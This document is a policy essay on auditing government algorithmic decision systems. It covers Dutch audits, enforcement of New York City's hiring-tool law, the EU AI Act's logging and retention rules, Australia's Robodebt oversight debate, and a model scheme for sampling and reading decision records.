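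Several organisations rejected some or all of the Netherlands Court of Audit's findings about them. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying. The court can make recommendations but can't order an agency to change its software, so it urged the responsible minister to intervene.

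The police algorithm learned from past crime data. If officers had once watched some neighbourhoods more closely, they would have recorded more crime there, and the police could be sent back to the same places because of the algorithm's predictions. The police hadn't checked for this bias or assessed the privacy risks. In *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022), two members of parliament later asked the justice minister about the objection that the court had applied the EU's general privacy law instead of the Dutch law on police data. Such disputes are healthy, and stated criteria make them possible. But the choice of privacy law wouldn't change the finding that the police had failed to check for bias.

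The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it was working on a register of algorithms ahead of the EU's AI Act. It also planned an implementation framework that drew on the court's criteria. These measures could help many more agencies than the nine the court had visited. They don't show whether the six algorithms would now pass.

In October 2024 the court published a broader review of AI in central government. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), the court counted 433 systems across 70 organisations. The organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the public register. Most of the systems were in the lowest risk class, and some did simple jobs such as taking notes in meetings. But an organisation that hasn't assessed a system has little basis for calling it low-risk.

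In its 2025 audit, the court examined another police system, iTrechter, which works with profiles. It answered questions about the results in June 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Its auditors had looked at individual profiles and the reasons the police gave for them, which came closer to reading decision records than the 2022 audit did. All the profiles had a clear purpose, but for about half, the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data and couldn't use a less intrusive method.

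The police had supported their choice of characteristics with objective information, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination, and a public prosecutor reviewed their reasons. But they had done nothing about indirect discrimination, where a characteristic that looks neutral singles out a particular group. They had again made no data protection assessment, four years after the court criticised the same omission in their crime prediction system. They also couldn't always show that iTrechter was secure, partly because its software was out of date, and they plan to replace it.

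### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion, whether it uses machine learning or simpler statistical methods. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its then commissioner, Mayuga (2025), explains the main rules in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

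In a bias audit, an independent auditor compares how an employer's hiring tool treats applicants of different sexes and racial groups. The State Comptroller separately audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023, when the law took effect, to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's article *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its own reviews.

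DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline with 12 calls, only three reached the right place. These figures come from *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post.

Problems with the hotline explain only part of why there were so few complaints. If real callers got through at the same rate as the auditors, the two complaints received would mean about eight attempts. Because the test included only twelve calls, the true share of calls that got through could have been as low as about 5%. Even that would mean only about 40 attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers.

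More basically, rejected applicants rarely know whether software ranked them. The law requires employers to tell them, but if an employer doesn't, the people most likely to complain don't know they have a reason to. Applicants who know about the tool see only their own result, so they can't tell whether the tool favours one group, much as American taxpayers couldn't see the racial gap in tax audits.

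People who looked for breaches had trouble too. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, and described extensive difficulties in locating the documents and extracting information from them. They could study only what employers had chosen to publish, and if an employer had published nothing, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether it was breaking the law or didn't use such a tool.

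### Checking the city's checks

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), another secondhand account, also reports this finding. A single company could account for several of these instances, and DCWP would still have to prove that any of them broke the law.

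If the breaches are all real, DCWP's reader sensitivity, the share of breaches its staff recognised, was about 6%. If half of all companies covered by the law were in breach, a perfect reader would need to check five companies to have at least a 95% chance of finding a breach, while a reader with 6% sensitivity would need to check about 100. Repairing the hotline would bring DCWP more cases, but its staff might still fail to recognise the breaches in them.

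The auditors found this weakness because they knew which companies DCWP had checked and could repeat the work. Neither a complaint nor a larger sample would have revealed it, since DCWP's own figures suggested that almost everyone obeyed the law. An agency could repeat its own checks without waiting for an outside audit by giving some of its finished reviews to a second reader who doesn't know the first result.

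DCWP committed to adopting most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate counts 13 recommendations and says they push DCWP towards looking for breaches itself. Law firms, consultants and vendors have warned employers to expect stricter enforcement. They may be right, but they sell help with compliance and so benefit from such warnings. Repeating the 12 calls and having auditors recheck another group of companies after DCWP has reviewed them would be a better test of whether enforcement has become stricter.

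### Infrequent, late and dependent on follow-up

The Comptroller's report came out almost two and a half years after Local Law 144 took effect. In the Netherlands, the court published its criteria in January 2021, almost eight years after the benefits department started using its discriminatory risk model and six months after it stopped. Audits take time because auditors must collect evidence and let the audited body respond. These steps make the findings more reliable, but people can keep losing money or jobs in the meantime.

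Audits also cover few systems. If the Dutch court tested nine AI systems a year, it would need 48 years to test the 433 it counted in 2024. Choosing systems by risk is sensible, since a note-taking program needs less attention than a system that decides on pensions. But to do this the court must know which systems exist and what they do, and the public register contained only one in 20.

An audit's scope can be narrow. When members of parliament asked about iTrechter, the court said it had not examined the sensor technology, such as number plate cameras. It gave similar answers to many of their other questions about government IT. A clean result for one part of a system is therefore weak evidence about the parts the auditors did not examine.

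The Dutch court can follow up each year, but it doesn't always check an agency's progress independently. By July 2025, the justice ministry had given security approval to only 12% of the systems it considered high-risk. The court reported that the backlog was as large as before, but didn't investigate further because the minister had already presented the ministry's progress.

New York City's management of its own AI shows how slowly an agency can respond to an audit. In February 2023 the State Comptroller found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, *State comptroller*, 2023). A follow-up three and a half years later, after AI had become far more capable, found that the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations (City & State, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

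One remaining weakness is that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that the office was reviewing the recommendations and had listed a record number of tools in its annual report in March. Agencies may be reporting more fully than before, or they may just be using more AI. The city could find out by searching the purchasing records and software of a few randomly chosen agencies for tools missing from the list.

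## The European Union's AI Act: who must keep the logs and who may see them

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. The organisations that supply and use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. But none of the Act's articles on logging, monitoring, incidents or access requires anyone to read the logs at set intervals, sample them at random or report what they find.

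The Act became law in 2024, but the duties to produce and keep logs have not started. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties will apply to new benefit systems from 2 December 2027.

The Act divides responsibilities between a provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. An agency that builds software for its own use is both. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes judging whether people qualify for essential public benefits.

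The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs. HMRC's data matching and the Australian system for cancelling payments only applied rules that people had written, so they would probably fall outside it. The Act covers more than machine learning, though, since the Omnibus lists expert systems as a type of AI.

### From a score to a stored log

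Suppose a Ms Lind applies to her municipality for housing support on 10 January 2028. A trained model scores applications for eligibility. The company that developed the model first sold it that month, so the new rules apply. The model gives her a score of 0.41, below the cut-off of 0.50, because a data feed wrongly lists her adult son and his wages as part of her household. An official sees the score and refuses her application.

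According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, or help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

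For Ms Lind's application, the company has to work out which events are relevant. As with Ms Arden's heating allowance, a reader could find the error only if the log holds the inputs as well as the result. Even then, the log may not show what the official did, because the duty to keep logs covers what the AI system generates automatically, and the official probably recorded the refusal in the municipality's own case software.

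Article 19, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires the provider to keep only the logs under its own control, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep these logs "for a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the company hosts the system, it may hold the only copy of the logs, and the municipality will then need a contract that lets its staff see them.

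### Keeping, monitoring and reading

Storing Ms Lind's log on a server fulfils the duty to keep it, even if nobody ever opens it.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates, following the provider's instructions for use. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The municipality could do this monitoring with a chart of scores and refusals, without opening any records. Suppose it decides 1,000 applications a month and normally refuses 30% of them. A new fault that wrongly refuses one more applicant in 100 raises the rate to 31%. Chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 1.4 percentage points, so staff would probably not notice the fault from the chart. If the fault had existed since the launch, the chart would show no rise. Someone who carefully read 300 random records would probably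 see at least one of these wrongful refusals.

The provider has a more demanding duty to monitor. Article 72, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* page, requires it to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act defines this post-market monitoring as activities to "collect and review experience" from the system's use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to read the records. A provider could comply by having experts read a random sample every quarter, but it could also argue that analysing statistics from its customers is enough.

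The provider is also badly placed to judge a case like Ms Lind's. It can confirm that the model handled the data correctly, but someone at the municipality has to find out where her son lives. Article 26 requires deployers to pass information to the provider only "where relevant".

A provider could use its instructions to require deployers to read the logs. If it told them to check 100 random decisions a month, a deployer that didn't would breach Article 26. But none of the articles discussed here requires the provider to include such an instruction, and a company competing for customers has some reason to leave it out.

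Article 26 contains one regular reporting duty. Organisations that use AI to identify people from recorded material, such as police searching old camera footage, must report that use to the regulators each year. The article doesn't require them to check how many identifications were right, and it requires no annual report from benefit agencies.

### What opens the logs to others

The national regulator that enforces the Act is called a market surveillance authority. It receives incident reports and can request logs. Bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain information through it.

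| Event | Operative words | What follows | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (Article 73) | "report any serious incident" | The provider reports to the regulator and investigates | Anomaly or complaint |
| Regulator's request (Article 21) | "reasoned request" | The provider gives access to logs under its control | Complaint, anomaly or formal audit |
| Request from a fundamental-rights body (Article 77) | "request and access any information or documentation" | The regulator supplies it, or obtains it from the provider or deployer | Complaint or formal audit |
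| Affected person's request (Article 86) | "clear and meaningful explanations" | The deployer explains the decision | Complaint |

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a model refused foreign applicants more often because of their origin, that could well qualify. The refusal Ms Lind received might only breach national benefit rules, and then nobody would have to report it. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies as a key issue that this threshold is difficult to assess uniformly.

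The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared on 26 September, almost eight weeks late. Under the draft, an incident can be reportable even if the system caused the harm only indirectly, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. This matters for benefits because an official usually makes the decision to refuse a claim after the system has scored it.

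*Article 73* of the AI Act gives providers up to 15 days to report most incidents, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods begin when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they may never begin if an agency never examines its decisions.

Once an incident is reported, the provider must investigate without delay, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the regulator also informs the bodies that protect them. Separately, Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

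A regulator can request logs from the provider without waiting for an incident, and deployers must cooperate with it. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the regulator under Article 85. The regulator could ask for 300 random logs from the housing system, but these provisions don't require it to do so regularly.

The Omnibus changed how fundamental-rights bodies obtain information. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows the old and new wording together. These bodies could previously demand documentation directly from a high-risk system's provider or deployer, and only had to inform the regulator. Now they ask the regulator, which must supply the material without undue delay and request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. This adds a step and makes them depend on the regulator's cooperation. But the new text covers "information"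 as well as documentation, which makes it easier to argue that the right extends to logs. It also entitles the bodies to a machine-readable format. They keep any power they have under other laws to go directly to an agency.

An equality body comparing thousands of scores might find a disparity that no single applicant could see. If the documents don't show whether somebody has broken the law, the body can ask the regulator to organise technical tests of the system. Testers could, for example, submit pairs of applications that differ only in nationality. Each country decides which bodies have these powers. Cyprus included its data protection commissioner, according to Mondaq's *Cyprus Identifies Authorities For The Protection Of Fundamental Rights* (2024).

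Ms Lind has no right under Article 86 to see the log. The article, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, entitles her to an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Someone at the municipality would probably have to open her record to write this explanation. If it mentions the size of her household, she can point out the mistake, and the municipality can correct her case. The municipality then decides whether to look for the same mistake in other cases.

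The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, and that without them deployers "risk operating without adequate scrutiny". An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one. People can use either right only if they know that software was involved. Article 26 requires deployers to tell them, but New York City's hiring law also required notice and almost nobody there complained.

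### A fault that surfaces after 17 months

The unlawful payment cancellations in Australia went unnoticed for 17 months. Suppose a fault in the housing system starts on 10 January 2028 and also goes unnoticed for 17 months, and the municipality deletes each log after exactly six months.

By 10 June 2029 the municipality has decided about 17,000 applications. It still has the logs for the roughly 6,000 decided since 10 December 2028 and has deleted the other 11,000. If the fault wrongly refused 1% of applicants, it harmed about 170 people, but the municipality can use the logs to identify only about 60 of them, and Ms Lind is not among those 60.

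The municipality could read a sample of the remaining logs to estimate how common the fault had been in the last six months. It could not assume the rate was the same before that, and an estimate would not show whom to repay. The ordinary case files may help, since national law may require an agency to keep them longer. But if they contain only the refusal and not the household data, the municipality would have to ask every refused applicant for the facts again.

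Even fewer logs could remain after a change of model. If the company had replaced the faulty version in November 2028, the municipality would have deleted that version's last log in May 2029, a month before anyone knew there was a problem.

Six months is a minimum, and an agency that keeps benefit logs for only that long may still breach the Act, because the period must also suit the system's purpose. People can dispute a refusal, or an agency can reclaim a payment, long after the decision, so an agency could reasonably conclude that it should keep the logs at least until any dispute or recovery ends. Data protection law, however, limits how long an agency may hold personal data without a good reason. Each agency has to work out for itself a period that satisfies both laws.

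The municipality would depend less on long storage if it read its logs regularly. If it drew a random sample from all its stored logs every three months, every log would have at least one chance of being drawn before deletion. With 300 records in each sample, a careful reader would probably find the 1% fault in the first one, in April 2028, when the municipality still had every faulty log. The municipality could then stop deleting logs and look for the other people affected.

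The Omnibus explicitly lets one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, order operators to "retain all data and documents" that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. The Office could give such an order to the company that built the system, but not to a municipality that had only bought it. Other deployers remain under national supervision.

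### The timetable, the guidance and the standards

The rules for high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act, including Articles 72, 73, 77 and 86 |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a voluntary template for the provider's monitoring plan |
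| 2 December 2027 | Logging, retention and deployer duties for Annex III uses, such as benefit eligibility |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The last date may matter most to public agencies. A high-risk system already on the market before the postponed rules start is exempt from the Act's duties unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. A municipality that buys a scoring product in 2029 could therefore have no logging duty under the Act for another year or more, if the company first sold the product in 2026 and has not significantly redesigned it. The exemption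 also gives agencies a reason to put off replacing an old system.

The same exemption weakens the right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the right takes effect, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But every system that scores benefit applicants today went into service before December 2027, so on a plain reading, their deployers have no duties under Article 86 yet.

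The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 February 2026, with a list of what each plan had to contain. That list could have included how many logs someone reads and how often. The Omnibus replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the European Parliament and Council say will offer providers "more flexibility". Providers of benefit systems will have three months between the deadline for that guidance and the start of the logging rules.

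The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. The guidelines could explain how a deployer must monitor a system and recommend a random sample. They would not bind agencies as the Act does, although countries must take them into account when setting penalties.

Technical standards are late as well. When a provider follows a standard the EU has recognised, the law presumes that the provider meets the matching requirement. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays to the standards, alternative guidance and national authorities. Without a recognised standard for logging, each provider must decide what a benefits log should contain, so two municipalities could end up with records that a reader can't compare.

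### Whether the law should require reading

There are good reasons not to set one reading schedule for every high-risk system. The category ranges from benefit scoring to face recognition and medical devices, and a sample that a national agency can manage could overwhelm a small town. Article 72 therefore requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Germany's tax offices also show that a legal duty to examine random cases doesn't ensure that officials read them properly. If an EU rule required every deployer to read 2% of its logs, staff might only skim many of them.

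Privacy is another reason to limit how long logs are kept and how many people can read them. A useful benefits log contains details of people's income, families and perhaps health, including those of the many applicants whose cases were decided correctly. The longer the logs are kept, the more data thieves and curious employees can find. The logs may also show how fast individual officials work, which a manager could misuse.

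But a log that nobody reads carries most of these privacy risks without helping Ms Lind. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that deployers often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough to show human oversight. The evidence it recommends includes a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and a route for escalating problems. This list is compliance advice and goes further than the wording of Article 26.

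The Omnibus also lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must delete the data afterwards. This could help an agency find a disparity like the one in American tax audits without guessing people's race from their names. But the provision expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

The arguments about cost and privacy support letting agencies choose how much to read, but they are a weaker defence of reading nothing. If the municipality read 300 of its 12,000 decisions a year and spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 75 hours, or about two weeks for one person. The reader would see 2.5% of the files and could do most of the work with names removed. Checking a household like Ms Lind's against other records would require her identity and take longer, so a realistic total could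 be several times higher. The Act would allow the municipality to do this. It would also allow the municipality to keep the logs for the required period, watch a chart and delete the logs unread, unless the provider's instructions required more.

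## Who should read the records

Under the EU's AI Act, an agency can keep its logs for the required period without deciding who will read them. An agency that wants them read can choose among at least seven kinds of reader, who differ in what they know, what they can access and what they lose by finding a fault.

| Reader | Knows | Access and authority | Reason to overlook a fault | Best trigger |
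|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the system | How the software behaves and what changed last week | Every record; can repair the software | The fault may be its own | Anomaly |
| Separate quality unit | The agency's manual and how staff apply it | Every record; can usually only report | Its managers publish the error rate | Periodic sampling |
| Lawyers | The Act and court rulings, often little about the software | What colleagues show them; can only advise | Colleagues want to hear yes | Tribunal ruling or change in the law |
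| Named senior owner | Costs and targets, rarely single files | Can order up any record and stop the system | A suspension counts against the owner's programme | Receives findings from all triggers |
| Internal audit | Controls and sampling | Every record; reports to the agency's head | The head approves its plans and budget | Formal audit |
| External auditor or ombudsman | How other agencies have failed | Can often demand records and publish, but seldom order changes | Little, though a small staff must pick its cases | Formal audit, or a pattern of complaints |
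| Affected person | The facts of their own life | Their letter and perhaps their file; can object | None if refused, a strong one if overpaid | Complaint |

The people who know a system best are usually the least independent of it. The team that operates the software can spot when it departs from its specification, as Australian staff did several times, but is badly placed to notice that the specification is unlawful. A lawyer can notice that if somebody explains what the software does. The affected person may be the only one who knows a relevant fact, such as that a son has moved out. An agency therefore needs several readers and has to decide which records each should read.

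People entitled to read records can still be unable to get them. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Anderson, 2025), a submission by the head of Australia's federal ombudsman's office, cites two state cases in which people asked for information about programs that had helped make decisions about them, one of which calculated rent subsidies. In both cases the review body ruled that the agency did not "hold" the information, because a private supplier had it. OAIC, Australia's privacy and freedom of information regulator, suggests requiring contractors to keep audit logs, preserve access to their systems and report harmful incidents. Without such contract terms, even the agency's own quality unit may have no records to review.

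Reviewers can also lack the authority to correct a decision they are certain is wrong. In November 2025, Australia made an automated tool compulsory for determining how much aged care support a person receives. Human assessors collected the data but could not override the result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review by July 2026. According to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by an independent member of parliament, reviewers could only reassess the person and re-enter the information in the same tool.

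### What existing rules assign

The most usable wording for assigning the work comes from computer security. Control AU-6, in the US standards institute NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to "review and analyze system audit records" for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity and to report the findings. The organisation must specify how often it reviews the records, what activity it looks for and which people or roles receive the findings, and an auditor can check whether it has done so.

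However, AU-6 is meant for detecting intrusions and misuse. The program that refused Ms Arden her heating allowance by counting her back pay as income was running normally, so a security analyst would have found nothing wrong with the record. Anyone who borrows the wording for decision records also needs to define what counts as a correct decision.

Finland's 2023 amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act and the Information Management Act allow an authority to automate a decision if the case needs no individual discretion, or if an official has already exercised it. To do so, the authority must control the quality of the process and decide who is responsible for it. The amendments cover only rules that people have written in advance, so they do not let authorities use trained models to make decisions.

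Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis", but lets them set the schedule. It makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible, unless the department's head names somebody else. Outside or other qualified experts must also review any system above the lowest of four impact levels before it goes into use. These peer reviewers can catch a bad design, but they see no real decisions because the system hasn't made any yet.

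In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 applies to federal agencies' use of AI. For high-impact uses, it requires testing and periodic human review where feasible. The terms "periodic" and "where feasible" allow an agency to read very few records. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver.

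The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 guide recommends that a law authorising automation name the position of a person "with ultimate responsibility for the decision", such as the head of the department. It also advises agencies to decide early who will monitor the system and who will act on the results. Before launch, they should have a plan for large-scale errors, with options from suspending decisions to waiving debts for everyone affected.

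None of these rules sets a number of decision records that someone must read. Canada's rules are the clearest about who is accountable for the system, while AU-6 has the clearest routine for reading records. An agency could combine the two without waiting for a new law.

### Reading a record and answering for it

Reading a record means opening it and judging whether the decision was right. Answering for a decision means explaining it to a court, parliament or the person affected, and having the power to change or stop the system. The head of a department answers for hundreds of thousands of decisions but will read almost none of the records, while a junior reviewer may read 2,000 a year and have no power over the software.

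Problems arise when an agency assigns one of these jobs and assumes it has covered both. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls the underlying difficulty the "problem of many hands", meaning that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Automation adds more contributors. A policy officer interprets the Act, an analyst turns the interpretation into business rules, a supplier writes the code, another agency provides the data, and a clerk confirms the output. The decision can be unlawful even if each of them did their own job reasonably well.

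HMRC had no senior owner for its Child Benefit checks, so nobody above the workshop had to approve dropping the payroll check. Naming an owner would have helped, but it isn't enough. Australian law gave the department's Secretary the power to cancel payments, so the Secretary was responsible for all 985 unlawful cancellations. Yet no finding reached the Secretary until outsiders raised the issue.

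An owner can reasonably object that it is unfair to answer for software they didn't write and can't inspect. So besides the title, the owner needs findings from readers who don't depend on the operating team, a deadline for replying to those findings, and the authority to suspend the software. If the owner must give written reasons for continuing after a warning, a later auditor can see who knew what and when, which is also why senior officials may dislike the requirement.

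Adding a person at the end of the process does not solve the problem either. Anderson warns that someone who is supposed to decide independently may in practice be "signing off on what is put to them". The agency can then blame the clerk, who can blame the software.

### The dispute over a public body in Australia

Australians have argued since 2023 about whether a public body should read some of these records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated the illegal welfare debts, recommended that the government consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, with "the power to monitor and audit" automated decision-making (Recommendation 17.2). The body would look at technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

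That list does not include whether decisions are lawful, so the unlawful payment cancellations could have passed a purely technical audit. Any new body would need lawyers as well as data scientists.

The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted the recommendation and promised to "consider" such a body. Because the Royal Commission had only asked the government to consider it, the government can carry out the recommendation in full without creating the body. In November 2024, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed the recommendation as "Ongoing".

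That month the government also opened a public consultation. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) lists 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, with varying safeguards. It proposes a consistent legal framework and leaves the question of an oversight body for the government to consider later, in light of that framework.

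Anderson objected to this order. He thought that oversight belonged in the framework itself and that the paper had explored little beyond requiring agencies to arrange regular external audits. He added that if agencies may keep their business rules secret for commercial or security reasons, someone independent must be able to inspect them. His office could gain work and money from such a change, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. Another response, the *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, criticised the paper for concentrating on legislation and neglecting enforcement.

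In August 2025, the Attorney-General's Department published a summary of the feedback it had received. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) reports 41 submissions and support for continuous monitoring, error correction and auditing. It does not mention a dedicated body.

In her March 2026 policy paper, Chaney calls for a body independent of government, such as the Ombudsman, to check that agencies follow the whole framework. Nearly 80% of the 761 people who answered her survey supported independent oversight, but they came from her constituency and chose to reply, so their answers are weak evidence of national opinion. Her better argument is that rules need someone to enforce them. The existing guide is voluntary, and the government's mandatory policy on AI does not cover most systems, because most only apply fixed rules.

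Outsiders also have little information about which agencies use automated decisions. iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use* describes a review of 23 federal bodies permitted to use them. Only four disclosed their use under the freedom of information scheme, and none had published a policy on it. Journalists and welfare advisers can't ask for the records of a system they don't know exists, but a body with legal powers could demand a list of the systems in use.

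The Ombudsman's office published a report on Robodebt in April 2017, but the scheme continued until 2019. Chaney's further argument that the scheme went unidentified for lack of independent oversight is therefore too simple. A stronger body would have to compare the scheme with the law itself, and an agency would have to respond to what the body found.

Cost is an obvious objection. If the body read 300 random records a year from one system under each of the 46 laws, at half an hour a record, it would read 13,800 records in 6,900 hours, which is the work of four or five full-time readers. Lawyers, technical staff and managers would multiply the cost, and some laws cover many systems. Even so, the cost would be small beside the A$2.4 billion in repayments and compensation that Robodebt led to. Finding people who understand both the law and the software may be harder than funding the work.

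Duplication is also a fair worry. The Ombudsman can already investigate automated decisions, OAIC covers privacy and access to information, and the national auditor, ANAO, can examine any federal programme. ANAO's *Management of automated decision-making* describes only what an audit of Services Australia's management of such decisions "would assess". OAIC warned the consultation about duplicated duties, such as a second risk assessment on top of the privacy one, but did not argue against a new body. Overlap is a reason to expand an existing office rather than create another, but it doesn't show that anyone is doing the work now.

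The objection I would take most seriously, were it not so easy to design around, concerns ownership inside agencies.

Managers may put less effort into looking for faults if they expect an outside body to find them. The outside body could limit this by rereading a sample of the agency's finished reviews and publishing how many faults the agency had missed. The agency would still have to read the records every month.

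By late 2026 the government had not chosen. In July it put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework, as one of five AI safety priorities. On 7 September Chaney introduced a bill, which The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says would carry out recommendation 17.2 and the recommendation for a legal framework. She told parliament that the government had implemented neither. The bill would give the Ombudsman review and audit functions, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a website that tracks parliament (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The site lists no stage after the day the bill was introduced. Four of the five other bills it lists for Chaney have dropped off the parliamentary agenda, so this one may well do the same.

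For example, the Ombudsman's office confirmed in April 2026 that it was investigating the aged care tool in response to complaints, about five months after the tool became compulsory. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argues that governments "shouldn't wait for public complaints before checking a computer's homework".

### When software reads first

An agency short of readers may want software to go through all 100,000 records and pass the doubtful ones to people. Insight does something like this for American disability decisions. But as with Insight's flags, checking only the selected records doesn't show what the software missed.

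Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong. The software selects 2,000 records, and 400 of these contain wrong decisions. The other 98,000 records contain the remaining 600.

To find faults the software missed, people can read a random sample of the records it passed over. Careful readers of 500 such records have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault and can expect to see about three. If they find exactly three, the best estimate is that the software missed about 600 faults, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 120 to 1,700, so the software may be catching anywhere from a fifth to three-quarters of all faults. The agency would need several such samples to tell whether the software works well.

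The readers should not know which records the software selected. If the 500 records it did not select arrive labelled "no problem found", readers will tend to skim them. Mixing them with the 2,000 selected records avoids this, but the agency needs to keep track of which are which for the calculation.

Sampling can't reveal an error that the reading software and the human readers share, such as one from a manual that misstates the law. The lawyer who checks the decision system against the Act should therefore also check the reading software's instructions. Using the same model to decide and to review is riskier still, because it may misread a document the same way both times.

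### An illustration: 100,000 decisions a year

The following assignment is an illustration that no agency is known to use and nobody has tested. In this example, Ms Arden's agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year on heating allowances and refuses 30% of applicants.

| Reader | Records and frequency | Standard | Findings go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Records behind any unusual weekly figure; the first 50 decisions after each software change | The written rules | Quality unit |
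| Complaint staff | The file of everyone who objects, by letter or phone | The facts and the regulation | Quality unit, with a monthly count by reason |
| Quality unit | 150 random records a month, plus 50 from one small group, a different one each month | The regulation, with a checklist that the lawyer has approved | Senior owner |
| Lawyer who did not help write the rules | The full rule set and 25 records each year, and before any change in the law takes effect; every tribunal ruling | The Act and court rulings, without the manual | Senior owner and quality unit |
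| Internal audit | 100 finished reviews a year, without seeing the first verdict | The same as the quality unit's | Head of the agency |
| External auditor or ombudsman | Its own random sample of 300 every three years, or sooner if complaints suggest a pattern | The law and published criteria | Parliament and the public |

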